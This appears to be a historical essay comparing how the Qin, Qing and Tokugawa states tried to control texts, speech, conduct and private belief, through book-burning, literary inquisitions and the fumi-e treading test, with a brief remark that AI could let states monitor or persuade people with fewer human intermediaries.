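# State control of belief in Qin China, Qing China and Tokugawa Japan, and what it suggests about AI

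## What it means for a state to control belief

Governments have often tried to stop their subjects from holding or passing on certain ideas. The Qin empire, which united China in 221 BCE, burned books. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, banned about 3,000 titles and punished writers along with their families. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government of Japan from 1603 to 1868, outlawed Christianity and made households prove each year that they were not Christian.

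In the port city of Nagasaki and the villages around it, people had to step on a metal Christian image to prove they were not Christians. Bible Portal's *Jejumi (Figure-Treading)*, a reprint of an old encyclopedia entry, describes how two messengers brought the images to each house in a box and laid them on the bare floor. Someone called out the names of the household, and each person in turn stepped on the images. Mothers held infants so that the infants' feet touched the metal. *Fumi-e*, on Singapore's heritage portal Roots, describes one surviving plaque, a bronze relief of the dead Christ on Mary's lap, fixed at the corners to a wooden base.

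When a villager stepped on the Christian image, the state learned only that the villager had stepped. Officials hoped to learn more because they believed that secret Christians would give themselves away by refusing or hesitating (de Raat, *Proselytization and Persecution*). That would work only if believers and unbelievers behaved differently in front of the image, and at first many did. Inoue Masashige, who supervised the campaign against Christianity from 1638 to 1658, noted that old women turned red, threw off their headdresses, breathed heavily and sweated when officers told them to step. He also knew that some of these women revered the same images in private (Nogueira Ramos 2021, *Neither Apostates nor Martyrs*).

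A Jesuit booklet of 1603 on contrition taught that people received absolution if they sincerely regretted their sins and promised to confess to a priest as soon as they could. *The Experiences of Christians During the Underground Years and Thereafter* (Nosco, 2007) describes how underground Christians came to rely on this teaching for forgiveness after treading on an image. A person who expects forgiveness can step on the image without much hesitation, and officials then cannot use the test to distinguish that person from a Buddhist neighbour.

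Historians differ on how far officials cared about inner belief. Nosco writes that the policy sought to control people's inner as well as outward lives, while Nogueira Ramos holds that the authorities checked formal compliance and did not want to probe what people believed. An inspection of 1660 in the villages north of Nagasaki supports Nogueira Ramos, at least for that area. The inspectors praised the people of Mie for their regular temple visits and very clean shrines, in much the same terms as they used for the other villages, and reported on the harvest in fuller and more varied detail. Many hidden Christians in Mie returned to Catholicism after 1868. Nosco is describing what the policy aimed at and Nogueira Ramos what the inspectors did, so they disagree less than they seem to. Nosco also finds that the state had become much less keen on enforcement by the end of the seventeenth century.

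### Texts, speech, conduct and private belief

A state that wants to control ideas can act on texts, speech and conduct, and can try to act on private belief. It can destroy texts or prevent their publication. Speech here means what people say to one another and to officials, and conduct includes acts such as attending a temple or stepping on a plaque. Private belief is what a person holds true, whatever they say or do in public. Officials can seize a text, overhear speech and watch conduct, but they can only infer belief, and the inference is weak whenever people have a reason to pretend. A state that controls one of these may still fail to control the others.

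Hidden Christians in Japan could preserve a text by memorizing it, and a search of their houses would not find it. Lords made Catholics clear Christian objects out of their houses, and few of the missionaries' writings stayed in use through the ban. Yet some village leaders could recite the whole contrition booklet from memory, although they could not understand most of it because it contained many Portuguese and Latin words.

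Control of speech, in turn, left much conduct untouched. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry for land, transport and tourism, the authorities were prepared to leave hidden Christians unpunished as long as they did not express their faith openly. Inoue's notes record that Christians had once admitted their faith when officers asked, but now concealed it as much as possible. They continued to practise in secret, and some carried holy images in the hilts of their short swords or hid the ashes of executed priests inside pillows and incense boxes. In 1805 officials "discovered" 5,200 Christians in four villages near Amakusa, south of Nagasaki. Nosco does not find it credible that communities of that size had escaped notice for so long, and concludes that officials had in effect allowed them a private sphere.

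A state can change what people do without changing what they believe. In 1645, officers in the domain of Ōmura questioned a woman from the village of Hasami about forbidden objects. She told them that the inspections had been so harsh that she trod on a Christian object and joined a Buddhist school. "However my heart was still Christian," she added. She had conformed at most twenty years earlier, and by every outward measure the policy had worked. This is outward conformity, which means saying and doing what the state requires whatever one believes. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's real views under such pressure.

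Control can also extend beyond its target. During the Qing book ban, publishers retreated from whole fields of writing, including many works that no official had forbidden. *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (Bai, Jia and Yang, 2024) studies 161,007 Chinese titles from the 1660s to the 1940s and attributes most of the decline to this chilling effect, in which people avoid even permitted writing because they fear punishment. Publishing in the same fields recovered from the 1840s, when the state's grip weakened, which suggests that interest in these subjects had survived seventy years of caution. But counts of titles measure what publishers dared to print, and are at best indirect evidence of what readers thought.

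### Orthodoxy, censorship, persecution and persuasion

Orthodoxy is the set of teachings a state approves and expects its subjects to profess. It can be detailed or minimal. Tokugawa orthodoxy required little of ordinary people. The woman from Hasami had belonged to the Zen school in Nagasaki and joined the Shingon school when she came home. The officers accepted either, since what mattered to them was that she was not a Christian.

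Censorship is action to stop texts or speech from circulating. Persecution is the punishment of people for their beliefs, for beliefs officials suspect they hold, or for the group they belong to. In most cases in the Qing campaign, the state confiscated the book and punished nobody, which was censorship alone. In a minority of cases it executed authors, editors or publishers and members of their families, which was also persecution. Historians call this kind of prosecution, over the supposed political meaning of a text, a literary inquisition.

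Persecution does not always produce even outward conformity. Between July 1612 and January 1615, a lord on the Shimabara peninsula, east of Nagasaki, had sixty-three Catholics killed or drove them to their deaths. Their fellow believers responded with processions and public prayers, and the shogunate moved the lord to another province.

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe by giving them reasons, teaching, examples or stories. Threats and rewards change the consequences of saying or doing something, so the old behaviour can return when the threats or rewards weaken. A person who has come to accept a teaching goes on professing it when nobody is watching. This is why a state might prefer persuasion if it could manage it, and why rulers who relied on punishment needed so many inspectors.

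The philosopher Xunzi, active in the third century BCE, argued that a ruler should educate the people in right behaviour so that they would not break the law. Li Si, the chief minister who probably designed the Qin empire's policies, is thought to have been Xunzi's student. In *The Reformation of Social Order in the Qin Empire*, Tong (2023) shows from newly discovered legal texts that the Qin government still relied on punishment and reward instead of indoctrination. In Japan, some opponents of Christianity later turned to persuasion. Around 1640 the Zen monk Sessō Sōsai, working in Nagasaki, argued against the doctrines themselves, above all miracles and God's omnipotence, because converts who had renounced the faith under duress could suddenly return to it.

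In practice, states mix these methods. A child is easier to persuade of the official teaching when censors have removed rival teachings. The distinction still matters when judging results, because a population may be quiet out of fear or conviction, and an inspector may be unable to tell which for decades.

### The three regimes

The **Qin** (221 to 206 BCE) began as one of several warring kingdoms. Its king, Ying Zheng, finished conquering the others in 221 BCE and took the title First Emperor. No census of the empire survives, but its successor, the Han dynasty, counted nearly 60 million people in 2 CE, so the Qin rulers must have governed tens of millions. They feared unsanctioned learning, and they feared weapons in the newly conquered east and south. Tong treats the suppression of that learning, including the book-burning decree of 213 BCE, and the disarming of those territories as parts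 of a single programme. The First Emperor meant the new order to be permanent, and said so in a stone inscription. He died in 210 BCE, and rebels brought down the dynasty within a few years. It lasted only about fifteen years, too short a time to show what its methods would have done over generations, so it serves here as a short-lived contrast to the Qing and Tokugawa.

The **Qing** (1644 to 1912) lasted eighteen times as long as the Qin. Its rulers were Manchu, a people from the north-east who conquered China and governed an overwhelmingly Han Chinese population, which had passed 300 million by 1800. Its ten emperors reigned from Beijing and worried throughout that educated Chinese might regard them as foreign usurpers. Consistent with that worry, Bai and colleagues find that officials banned the largest shares of books in chronicle history, imperial decrees and memorials, military strategy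 and various religions, fields that tended to touch on the dynasty's right to rule. Censorship was heaviest under the Qianlong Emperor, who reigned from 1735 to 1796. His scholars compiled the Complete Library, a vast imperial collection begun in 1772, and the project gave officials the occasion to examine the books people owned.

In **Tokugawa** Japan (1603 to 1868), the shogun, a hereditary military ruler, governed from Edo, now Tokyo. Japan also had an emperor in Kyoto, but he had little power, and the country was not strictly an empire. Fifteen men of the Tokugawa family held the office of shogun. Under them, some 260 lords ran their own domains, with their own officials and taxes, and some enforced the shogun's religious rules more strictly than others. The country had roughly 30 million people for most of the period. About 300,000 were Catholic just before the ban on Christianity in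 1614, the result of a mission that began in 1549. The shoguns feared religious loyalties they did not control, and Christianity also had foreign priests. A revolt of largely Christian peasants at Shimabara and Amakusa in 1637 and 1638 deepened that fear. The state also banned some Buddhist groups, which Nosco counts among the religious problems it faced.

The Japanese ban lasted 259 years, until 1873, five years after the shogunate fell. Morris (2018), in *Anti-Kirishitan Surveillance in Early Modern Japan*, lists the means of enforcement that officials built up over that time: informants, registration at Buddhist temples, registries and tests of faith. Yet the state may never have controlled what people believed in a village like Mie. The question of how long control lasted therefore needs separate answers for the rule, what people did, the circulation of the forbidden idea and what people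 thought.

AI might change how far a state can control belief. All three states relied on people to watch their subjects, and these people had their own interests. Lords wanted taxes and saw little to gain from disturbing a village that paid quietly. Around 1640, four in five Japanese temples could not support themselves from their land alone and needed their parishioners' money, which gave monks little reason to pry. Even generous bounties persuaded few people to inform on their neighbours. A state with an AI system that could watch very many people, or talk with each of them and shift what they believed, might need far fewer such intermediaries. It might also be able to influence private belief, whereas the inspectors at Nagasaki could only record whether someone stepped on a Christian image.

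## Destroying texts in the Qin empire

The Qin attempt to control belief began with texts. In 213 BCE, eight years after the conquest, Li Si proposed that the state take most books out of private hands, and the First Emperor approved. The wording of his proposal survives in the *Shiji*, a history of early China that Sima Qian completed about a century later, partly from work by his father, Sima Tan.

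### The decree of 213 BCE

*Framing the Qin collapse* (Tong, 2021) gives Li Si's text in Chinese and English. Li Si began by complaining that people who had studied privately judged every new ordinance by what they had learned. They objected silently at court, he wrote, argued in the streets, and made their names by disparaging the ruler. If nobody stopped them, he warned, the ruler's power would shrink and factions would form.

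He then asked that archivists burn every historical record in their offices except Qin's own, and that private owners hand in three kinds of writing: the *Songs*, a collection of some three hundred old poems; the *Documents*, speeches ascribed to the kings and ministers of antiquity; and the "speeches of the hundred schools", a phrase whose meaning scholars dispute. The governor and the military commandant of each district would jointly burn the writings handed in. Anyone who still had the books after thirty days would be tattooed and sentenced to hard labour building walls.

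The law punished talk more heavily than ownership. Anyone who discussed the *Songs* and *Documents* was to be executed in the marketplace, and anyone who used the past to criticise the present was to be executed together with their whole clan. The meaning of the verb translated here as "discussed" is unclear. Chik (2022) reports in *Imagined Confucian Legacy* that an early commentator took it to mean meeting to talk about the two books, while the historian Xin Deyong thinks it means quoting them in support of an argument. On Xin's reading, a person who recited an old poem at home broke no rule about speech, but still had to give up the written copy.

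Officials who knew of an offence and failed to prosecute it shared the offender's punishment, which gave them a strong reason to enforce the decree. The decree exempted books on medicine, divination and horticulture. People who wanted to study the law could learn it from officials. Sima Qian does not say how many books were burned or how many people were punished under the decree.

The penalty was lightest for owning a text, heavier for discussing it, and heaviest for using it against the government, which suggests that Li Si cared most about criticism. He also complained about what people thought, but no clause punished people for their thoughts.

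The decree also exempted the erudites, about seventy scholars whom the court employed to advise on ritual and history, and let them keep the forbidden books. Tong points out that Qin rulers still needed ritual specialists and used traditional ritual language in their own propaganda. The decree therefore made the state the only place where anyone could lawfully study the *Songs* and *Documents*, which suggests that the court wanted to control access to the texts rather than destroy every copy.

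The case of Fu Sheng fits this badly. Sima Qian describes him as a former Qin erudite, yet he hid a copy of the *Documents* in a wall. Chik infers that the court tolerated only versions it approved of, perhaps because some came with commentaries that invited criticism. The clause also allows a simpler explanation, that it protected the books of the erudites' office but not a scholar's own copy at home.

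### Han Fei on forbidding thought

The idea behind the decree is older than Li Si's petition. Han Fei (d. 233 BCE) was a thinker whose work the First Emperor reportedly admired, and by tradition he was a fellow student of Li Si. He held that the best way to prevent treachery was to forbid people's "heart-minds" (the Chinese word covers both thinking and feeling), the next best was to forbid their speech, and the last was to forbid their acts. The ranking makes sense because a ruler who forbids acts must watch everyone all the time, which is unnecessary if subjects never think of disobeying.

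In Han Fei's account, disloyal thoughts begin with scholars who praise the kings of antiquity and dress up their arguments in fine language. Their listeners compare the present law with an idealised past and come to doubt it. Rulers make things worse by honouring these scholars, while people who listen to officials and follow instructions are considered crude. Others see which behaviour earns respect and copy it.

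His remedy was to remove the source. In a well-run state, he wrote, the law would replace books, officials would replace teachers, and soldiers would show courage in battle instead of in private swordsmanship. Li Si's petition has almost the same phrase about officials as teachers. In Tong's reading, people exposed only to approved teaching would come to accept devotion to the law and to war as their own values.

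Officials cannot apply Han Fei's best method directly. The state can control what people read and hear, and hope that belief follows. This could work only slowly, because adults in 213 BCE already knew the old stories and a decree could not make them forget. It might have worked on their grandchildren if the dynasty had lasted. The Qin also did less than Han Fei wanted, because Li Si kept the sayings of the former kings under state control instead of eliminating them.

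### The banquet and the petition

In Sima Qian's account, the decree followed an argument at a palace banquet. A courtier praised the First Emperor for replacing the old kingdoms with centrally governed districts. Chunyu Yue, an erudite from the eastern region of Qi, objected. He said earlier dynasties had lasted a thousand years because they gave lands to sons, brothers and deserving ministers, and that he had never heard of anything lasting that ignored ancient practice. The emperor turned to Li Si, who ridiculed such scholars and proposed the burning. Historians long read this as a conflict between Confucians, who revered antiquity, and Legalists, a later label for thinkers such as Han Fei who relied on law, reward and punishment.

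Tong argues that Li Si's words in this scene join two texts. Tong thinks a later writer composed the speech replying to Chunyu Yue, but that the petition containing the complaint and the clauses is a genuine Qin decree. Officials writing to the emperor said they "braved death" to report, called themselves "your servant" and left out their family names. The petition follows all three conventions and the speech breaks them. The petition also has the same structure as a Qin ordinance now at the Yuelu Academy in southern China, with a statement of the problem, the words "your servants petition", and a closing line in which the emperor approves.

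The petition's vocabulary also suggests that it is older than the *Shiji*. Tong counted the punishment "tattooed and made a wall-builder" at least 84 times in four collections of Qin and early Han legal manuscripts. In the whole *Shiji* it occurs only in this petition and in a shorter copy of the petition in Li Si's biography. The Han government abolished the punishment in 167 BCE, so a writer inventing the petition in Sima Qian's day would probably not have thought of it. The petition also conflicts with the speech, in which Li Si scorns scholars like Chunyu Yue, who was an erudite, because it lets the erudites keep their books.

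This argument has some weaknesses. The Yuelu Academy bought its manuscripts, which probably came from a looted tomb, although Tong finds physical signs that they are genuine. A forger who knew Qin government well might have imitated the style of the petition, but that would have been hard. Tong points to another manuscript whose writer tried to imitate a Qin decision but mistakenly added a phrase used in letters. Tong also cannot prove who joined the speech to the petition, since Sima Qian may have found them already combined.

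The Yuelu ordinance gives another reason to distrust the *Shiji*'s anecdotes. In the ordinance, the First Emperor admires the trees on Mount Xiang and forbids logging there, whereas in the *Shiji* he orders men to strip the mountain bare because a storm had delayed him.

If Tong is right, the clauses are good evidence but the quarrel at the banquet is not. The quarrel is also an unlikely cause, because the erudites mostly advised on ritual and the First Emperor often ignored them. But without it, it is hard to explain why the burning happened when it did, since the court had already debated restoring regional lords soon after the conquest and nobody burned books then.

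Several modern historians doubt that the decree was an attack on Confucians as such. According to Petersen, the "speeches of the hundred schools" were mostly collections of instructive historical anecdotes. If so, Li Si was confiscating the material people used to criticise the present by appeal to the past, rather than targeting philosophy as a whole. Kern found the language and values of the older classical tradition in the inscriptions that the First Emperor set up on mountains. He concluded that the emperor wanted to appropriate this tradition for the state, and that the inscriptions and the burning both served this end. Nylan's work on the Han, the next dynasty, makes it hard to identify a Confucian party at all, because the word *ru*, usually translated as "Confucian", could mean an expert in old texts and ceremonies, a committed follower of Confucius or simply an official.

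Pines argues that the policy was institutional, since Li Si proposed no reprisals against his opponents at court, and that it aimed to make scholars dependent on the ruler. In a review of Kern's *The Stele Inscriptions of Ch'in Shih-huang*, Pines (2014) accepts that the burning amounted to a "nationalization" of learning, but finds Kern's picture of the regime's relations with the Ru "too rosy" at times, since the ban hurt many of them, perhaps most, including some of the erudites. In *Another Life of the First Emperor*, a review of a book by Barbieri-Low, Pines also describes a "brutal assault on independent scholars" and counts it among the things that weakened the regime.

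Tong objects to calling the policy merely institutional, because it was meant to unify thought. Tong seems right about the aim, which is compatible with Kern and Pines's view that the government pursued it by bringing teachers and books under its control rather than by refuting anyone's doctrine.

### The killing of the 460 masters

Sima Qian dates a mass killing to the following year, 212 BCE, and later writers joined the two events in the phrase "burning the books and burying the Ru". The First Emperor had paid specialists in esoteric arts to find him an elixir of immortality. Two of them criticised him and fled. He ordered an inquiry among the "masters" in the capital, who accused one another, and he had about 460 of them killed. His eldest son, Fusu, protested that these masters all recited and imitated Confucius, and the emperor sent him away to the northern frontier.

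*Burying the Scholars Alive* (Neininger, 1983) argues that the victims were magicians and that Han writers invented the Confucian martyrs. Lu Jia, who had lived under the Qin and advised the first Han emperor, listed the First Emperor's crimes without mentioning the book burning or the killing of scholars. Jia Yi, a generation later, condemned the burning but recorded no martyrs. He also explained why no scholar at the Qin court had dared to speak out, which is hard to reconcile with 460 of them having died for their beliefs.

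On this account, the phrase about burying the Ru first appears in a preface by Kong Anguo, a descendant of Confucius, who said that his family had hidden books in the walls of their house. Sima Qian had consulted Kong Anguo, and Neininger thinks Sima Qian told the story of the magicians as he knew it and added the half-sentence about Confucius out of loyalty to his teacher.

Wei Hong, a first-century CE scholar, told a more detailed version in which the emperor has pumpkins planted in a warm valley in winter and invites about seven hundred scholars to debate how they could grow there. While they argue, a hidden mechanism fills the valley with earth. Sima Qian's verb for the killing, *keng*, came from a word for a pit, and he used it elsewhere for armies that trapped and destroyed an enemy. After Wei Hong, readers took it to mean burying alive. Even Wang Chong, a first-century writer who made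 a point of exposing legends, accepted that the emperor had buried Confucians. He rejected only the claim that the emperor did so to wipe out the *Songs* and *Documents*.

Neininger's case relies on an absence of evidence and on a preface of doubtful authorship. The current text of Lu Jia's book goes back to a reconstruction of 1502, so a passage could be missing, though Neininger replies that later Confucians would have quoted such useful evidence. The preface is a bigger problem. Chik notes that the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi doubted that Kong Anguo wrote it, because its style did not look early enough. If Zhu Xi was right, Sima Qian's account is the oldest, and the remark about Confucius needs another explanation.

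Chik suggests that Sima Qian chose vague words for the victims because he wanted readers to see them as Ru (Confucians). Magicians and Ru also overlapped. Dong Zhongshu, one of the most famous Ru of the Han, was an expert in making and stopping rain, and based his methods on a classic, the *Spring and Autumn Annals*. People in 212 BCE might not have understood the question of whether the dead were magicians or Ru.

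Some historians doubt that the killings happened, and the *Shiji* is the only early source for them. In Sima Qian's account, the emperor was angry about wasted money and slander, so the killings are weak evidence that the Qin persecuted Confucian belief.

### What disappeared and what survived

The loss of the rival states' chronicles hurt Sima Qian most as a historian. He wrote that they had existed only in official archives and that the Qin destroyed them all. The *Songs* and *Documents* reappeared because many households had kept copies. For the centuries before the conquest, he had to work from Qin's own annals, which were brief and gave no months or days.

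He exaggerated a little. The chronicle of the small state of Lu, the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, survived because teachers had long used it. Around 280 CE, robbers opened a tomb in the former state of Wei and found a Wei chronicle on bamboo strips. But the pattern he described is plausible. Although the decree threatened people with death for discussing the *Songs*, it did more damage to dull official records that nobody outside an archive had copied.

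In 206 BCE the rebel general Xiang Yu took the Qin capital and burned its palaces, destroying many of the texts the state had kept for itself. Sima Qian reports that the palaces burned for three months. Neininger notes that modern historians have blamed the rebels' destruction of the imperial library, more than the decree, for the large gaps in early Chinese literature. The decree may have made the fire more damaging, because officials had confiscated private copies and many of the state's copies were probably in one city. Before the fire, Xiao He, an officer of the future first Han emperor, carried off the government's laws, maps and registers, but no inventory of the rest survives.

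Hidden books could still be lost. Fu Sheng hid a copy of the *Documents* in a wall of his house and fled the civil wars. When he returned, he found 29 chapters, and dozens were missing. He taught from what remained, and through him scholars in the east learned the text again. The Han historian Ban Gu explained that the *Songs* survived whole because people recited them and did not depend on bamboo and silk. Scholars in Lu were still chanting, playing music and practising the old rites when an army besieged the city in 202 BCE.

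The ban was still law at that point because the Han founders had taken over much of the Qin legal code. Emperor Hui, the second Han ruler, did not repeal the rule against owning books until 191 BCE. The ban was therefore formally in force for twenty-two years, fifteen of them after the Qin fell. People seem to have ignored it well before the end. Lu Jia, for example, kept quoting the *Songs* and *Documents* to the first Han emperor, who complained that he had won the empire on horseback but then asked Lu Jia to write him a book.

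Manuscripts from tombs show some of what later readers had lost. ChinaFile's *A Revolutionary Discovery in China* describes three finds of bamboo strips buried around 300 BCE: some 800 that archaeologists recovered at Guodian in 1993, about 1,200 that the Shanghai Museum bought the next year, and nearly 2,000 that reached Tsinghua University in 2008. Several of the texts come from the circle of Confucius's followers and argue that a king should hand his throne to the most able person, not to his son. "To abdicate and not monopolize is the fullest expression of sagehood," one author wrote. In the books that scholars kept copying, abdication is an event of the remote past.

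The Qin may not be to blame for this. The strips had been underground for almost a century by 213 BCE, so we cannot tell from them whether anyone was still reading such arguments then. According to ChinaFile, the fires probably destroyed fewer works than later editors lost when they recopied bamboo texts onto silk and paper in a standardised script. Editors who worked for hereditary emperors may also have seen little reason to copy an argument against hereditary rule.

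### The Mohists

The Mohists, followers of the fifth-century thinker Mozi, are the best candidate for a school that the Qin destroyed. They taught that people should care for everyone impartially and that rulers should appoint officials on merit. They condemned wars of aggression, costly funerals and music, and trained as experts in defending besieged towns. Han Fei named them, along with the Ru, as the most prominent scholars of his day. By the time Sima Qian wrote, some 130 years later, the Mohists had disappeared as an organised movement. His history of half a million characters gives Mozi twenty-four, and he was unsure when Mozi had lived.

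The burning came between those two dates, and the decree's phrase "speeches of the hundred schools" seems to include Mohist writings, though on Petersen's reading it may not. Either way, the decree explicitly named the books of the Ru, and the Ru still flourished. Of the 71 chapters of the *Mozi* that Han librarians counted, 53 survive. So the burning cannot explain the outcome unless the two schools also differed in some other way.

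Historians have proposed several explanations for the decline of Mohism. Unification ended the sieges that had given Mohist engineers their living. The movement had a grand master and near-military discipline, which an emperor who was collecting his subjects' weapons would have disliked, and Han Fei had condemned private swordsmen along with private scholars. The Mohists' support for thrifty funerals and a ban on music had little appeal for the families who staffed the government. The Han court later paid scholars for knowing the Ru classics but not the *Mozi*.

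Knowing when the Mohists disappeared would help to decide between these causes, but the evidence is thin. A Han account of a court debate held in 81 BCE refers to Ru and Mohists who had gathered earlier at the courts of two southern kings. If real Mohists were there, the school had outlived the Qin by decades and the burning was at most one cause of its decline among several. But by then "Ru and Mo" had become a set phrase for scholars in general. We can say only that the Mohists depended on an organisation as well as on books, and that a government can break up an organisation more easily than it can find every copy of a text.

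### The banned books as a canon

The *Songs* and *Documents* eventually became official reading. Under Emperor Wu (r. 141–87 BCE), the Han court reserved the posts of erudite for specialists in the Five Classics, which included both books. Dong Zhongshu urged the emperor to make Confucian texts the imperial teaching and to cut off the rest. Kern observes, and Pines agrees, that Emperor Wu's suppression of private learning did not differ in principle from the Qin's.

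The Han court used different means. It rewarded outward conformity with careers instead of threatening tattooing as a punishment, as Li Si had. Gongsun Hong, a former pig-breeder, rose to the highest offices as an interpreter of the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, and Sima Qian remarked drily that scholars throughout the empire now followed the trend.

The story of the persecution helped unite this mixed group. Neininger describes two camps that both used it. New Text scholars argued that they had to rebuild the teaching of Confucius from oral tradition because the fire had destroyed so much. Old Text scholars answered with manuscripts supposedly found in the walls of his family's house. Nylan doubts that the Han had two such clearly opposed camps. The story's usefulness doesn't prove that anyone invented it, but these scholars had a strong motive to preserve it.

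Chik finds the same motive in Sima Qian's choice of whom to write about. Of the 39 scholars in his chapter on the Ru, 28 came from Qi and Lu, Confucius's home region. He presented their predecessors as the victims of the First Emperor, and this suffering for the old books gave the scholars a claim to interpret them. Their interpretations differed, however. Sima Qian lists separate traditions of reading the *Songs* in Lu, Qi and the northern region of Yan, and all three could cite the burning to explain why their versions differed.

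## Punishing writers in Qing China

For most of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Qing writers had no list like the one in the Qin decree, which named the books people had to give up. A literary inquisition usually began when an accuser found disloyalty in a finished poem, history or dictionary, and the emperor made the final decision on whether the accuser was right.

Chinese writers had long hidden political criticism in poems and historical commentaries, so the emperors had some reason to look for double meanings. Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, add that the emperors were not reassured by professions of loyalty because they knew that scholars who disliked Manchu rule had an incentive to pretend to support it.

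### From denunciation to sentence

Wang Xihou, a dictionary-maker in his sixties from the southern province of Jiangxi, had reported a fellow villager, Wang Longnan, who had come home despite being banished for stirring up lawsuits. Wang Longnan took revenge by searching Wang Xihou's dictionary for disloyalty. He found a remark that the official dictionary, which the Kangxi emperor (r. 1661–1722) had commissioned, held some 46,000 characters in an order that made each one hard to find. He told the county magistrate that the remark cast doubt on the late emperor's scholarship.

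The magistrate sent Wang Xihou's book to the provincial governor, Haicheng, whose consultants searched it for suspect passages. They concluded that Wang had broken the law but had not committed treason, and recommended stripping him of his examination degree. Haicheng saw little wrong with the book but reported it to Beijing because he feared what would happen if he kept quiet. The Qianlong emperor read it himself and was furious, partly because Wang had printed the personal names of three Qing emperors in full, which custom forbade. He accused Haicheng of missing the worst passages.

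The case then went to the Board of Punishments, the central ministry of justice, which investigated more than a hundred people. The state executed Wang in December 1777. According to Xue and Koyama, it also killed his sons and enslaved twenty-one other relatives. Haicheng, whom the emperor had earlier commended for finding subversive books, narrowly escaped execution.

Officials at each level could drop a case, but they had a strong reason to pass it on. A governor lost little by forwarding a harmless book, but he could lose his post or his life if he held back one that later angered the emperor. The emperor's judgement was hard to predict. One writer got into trouble for a line asking why the "clear wind", which cannot read, turns the pages of his book. The word for "clear" is also the name of the Qing dynasty, and readers at court took the line as a joke about uncultured Manchus. An accuser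 reported another man for using "clear wind" in a bad sense and praising the "bright moon", since "bright" is the name of the Ming, the dynasty the Manchus had replaced. This time the emperor changed his mind at the last moment, remarking that poets could hardly avoid such common phrases.

The Qing code punished treason with death by slicing. The sentence also included death for the offender's father, sons, brothers and other close male relatives over fifteen, slavery for the women and younger boys, and confiscation of the family's property. If the offender had already died, officials dug up the body and mutilated it. Confucian teaching stressed continuing the family line, so the penalties on relatives frightened people who might have risked their own lives. In one case, the emperor regretted that the offender had no extended family to punish.

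Xue and Koyama count 86 cases between 1661 and 1788, using a strict definition that leaves out open rebellion. A looser list has 180. Among the 86, the court imposed the death penalty in almost half of the cases for which the punishment is known, and in a small minority it only destroyed the writing. The victims held examination degrees in 54 cases, but fortune-tellers were also prosecuted.

Xue and Koyama explain this severity with a signalling model. People in the model rebel if they think a ruler is both illegitimate and weak. They know whether he is legitimate, but they cannot see how strong he is. Persecution takes officials who can find suspects, question witnesses and collect books, so it is harder for a weak ruler than a strong one. A strong ruler from a dynasty of doubtful legitimacy can therefore deter rebellion by persecuting people, largely regardless of their guilt, because a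 weak ruler would find it too hard to do the same.

The model fits the timing of the cases, which peaked under the Qianlong emperor, when the country was at peace and nobody was openly challenging the dynasty. But a ruler who sincerely feared hidden enemies would have left much the same record, and the emperor's rage at a dictionary looks more like fear or wounded pride than calculation. The model may describe what the punishments achieved better than why the emperors ordered them.

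### Histories of the Ming

The early cases often concerned the recent past. Zhuang Tinglong, a rich man from the lower Yangtze region who had gone blind, bought an unfinished history of the Ming and paid scholars to complete it. After he died, his family printed the book, and a dismissed official denounced them. In the proceedings that began in 1661, the government executed about seventy people and punished more than a thousand in all.

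The dynasty also needed scholars, and for a time it tried to attract them. In 1679 the Kangxi emperor held a special examination to recruit eminent men for an official history of the Ming. *Shaping the World of Scholars* (Bai 2020) describes how Wan Sitong, a Ming loyalist, first refused to take part and then worked on the project for more than twenty years as a private scholar. His teacher Huang Zongxi avoided joining, but the government made him hand over his historical materials. The state tolerated Wan's loyalty to the Ming as long as his scholarship served its version of events.

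The Kangxi emperor was also tolerant about sources. Chinese books dated events by emperors' reign titles, so a writer who used a Ming prince's title after 1644 could seem to be calling the prince the lawful ruler. According to Okamoto's *The Situation of Chinese Censorship under Emperor Yongzheng*, the emperor declared in 1681 that officials should not ban older anthologies for using such titles.

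Thirty years later, a censor accused Dai Mingshi, a member of the court's Hanlin Academy, over a collection of essays. Dai had used the reign titles of Ming princes who held out in the south, and had argued that historians should record their courts. The state beheaded him in 1713, although a careful writer who remembered the declaration of 1681 could have thought he was safe. Another scholar, Fang Bao, went to prison because his name was on a preface to the collection, which he had not written.

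The Yongzheng emperor (r. 1723–1735) was harsher. Historians often say that there were more literary inquisitions in his thirteen-year reign than in nearly 280 years of Ming rule. Some served court politics. When the emperor turned against the general Nian Gengyao, he also punished Qian Mingshi, who had merely written a poem praising Nian. He made Qian hang a tablet over his gate calling him a criminal against Confucian doctrine, ordered high officials to write poems ridiculing him, and had the poems published as a book. He soon used print on a much larger scale to defend himself.

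### Zeng Jing and the dead scholar

Zeng Jing was a schoolteacher in the southern province of Hunan who had failed to rise through the examinations. He admired Lü Liuliang (1629–1683), a Confucian philosopher who had refused to serve the Qing. Students across the empire used Lü's editions of model examination essays, and his comments on the classics spread his political views. Lü held that the line between Chinese and barbarians mattered even more than a subject's duty to a ruler, which implied that Chinese people owed the Manchu emperors no loyalty.

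In 1728 Zeng sent his student Zhang Xi with a letter to Yue Zhongqi, the general who governed the north-western provinces. Zeng chose Yue because he was thought to descend from Yue Fei, a twelfth-century hero who had fought the Jurchen, the ancestors of the Manchus. In the letter, Zeng urged Yue to rebel and accused the emperor of plotting against his father, driving his mother to her death and killing his brothers.

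Yue had Zhang tortured, but Zhang revealed nothing. Yue then pretended to be persuaded and swore an oath with him to join the revolt. Zhang told him that Zeng had sent him and that they both admired Lü, and Yue reported everything to Beijing. Officials arrested Zeng in Hunan and Lü's surviving relatives and followers in Zhejiang.

The law called for Zeng to die by slicing, but the emperor chose to argue with him instead. He sent written questions to Zeng in prison, and Zeng replied that rumours and Lü's books had misled him and that he now saw how good the emperor was. The emperor printed these exchanges with his own edicts in a book whose title means roughly *Great Righteousness Resolving Confusion*. He ordered every school in the empire to keep a copy and threatened to punish education officials whose students did not know it.

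In the book, the emperor answered Lü by arguing that the distinction between the Chinese and the barbarians had changed over history and that Qing rule had made the Chinese people better off. He pointed out that sage kings of antiquity had come from peoples on the edge of the Chinese world, and that their virtue had made them legitimate. He could draw on older Confucian thought for this argument. As Bai recounts, the ninth-century writer Han Yu held that Confucius had treated foreign rulers as Chinese once they adopted Chinese ways.

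The emperor was trying to change private belief by giving reasons, on a scale that neither the Qin nor the Tokugawa matched. The attempt had two serious weaknesses. Zeng's change of heart was poor evidence for the argument, because it came in prison while he faced death by slicing. And the emperor could not refute the stories about his family without repeating them, so many students must have learned from a compulsory textbook that people suspected their ruler of murder.

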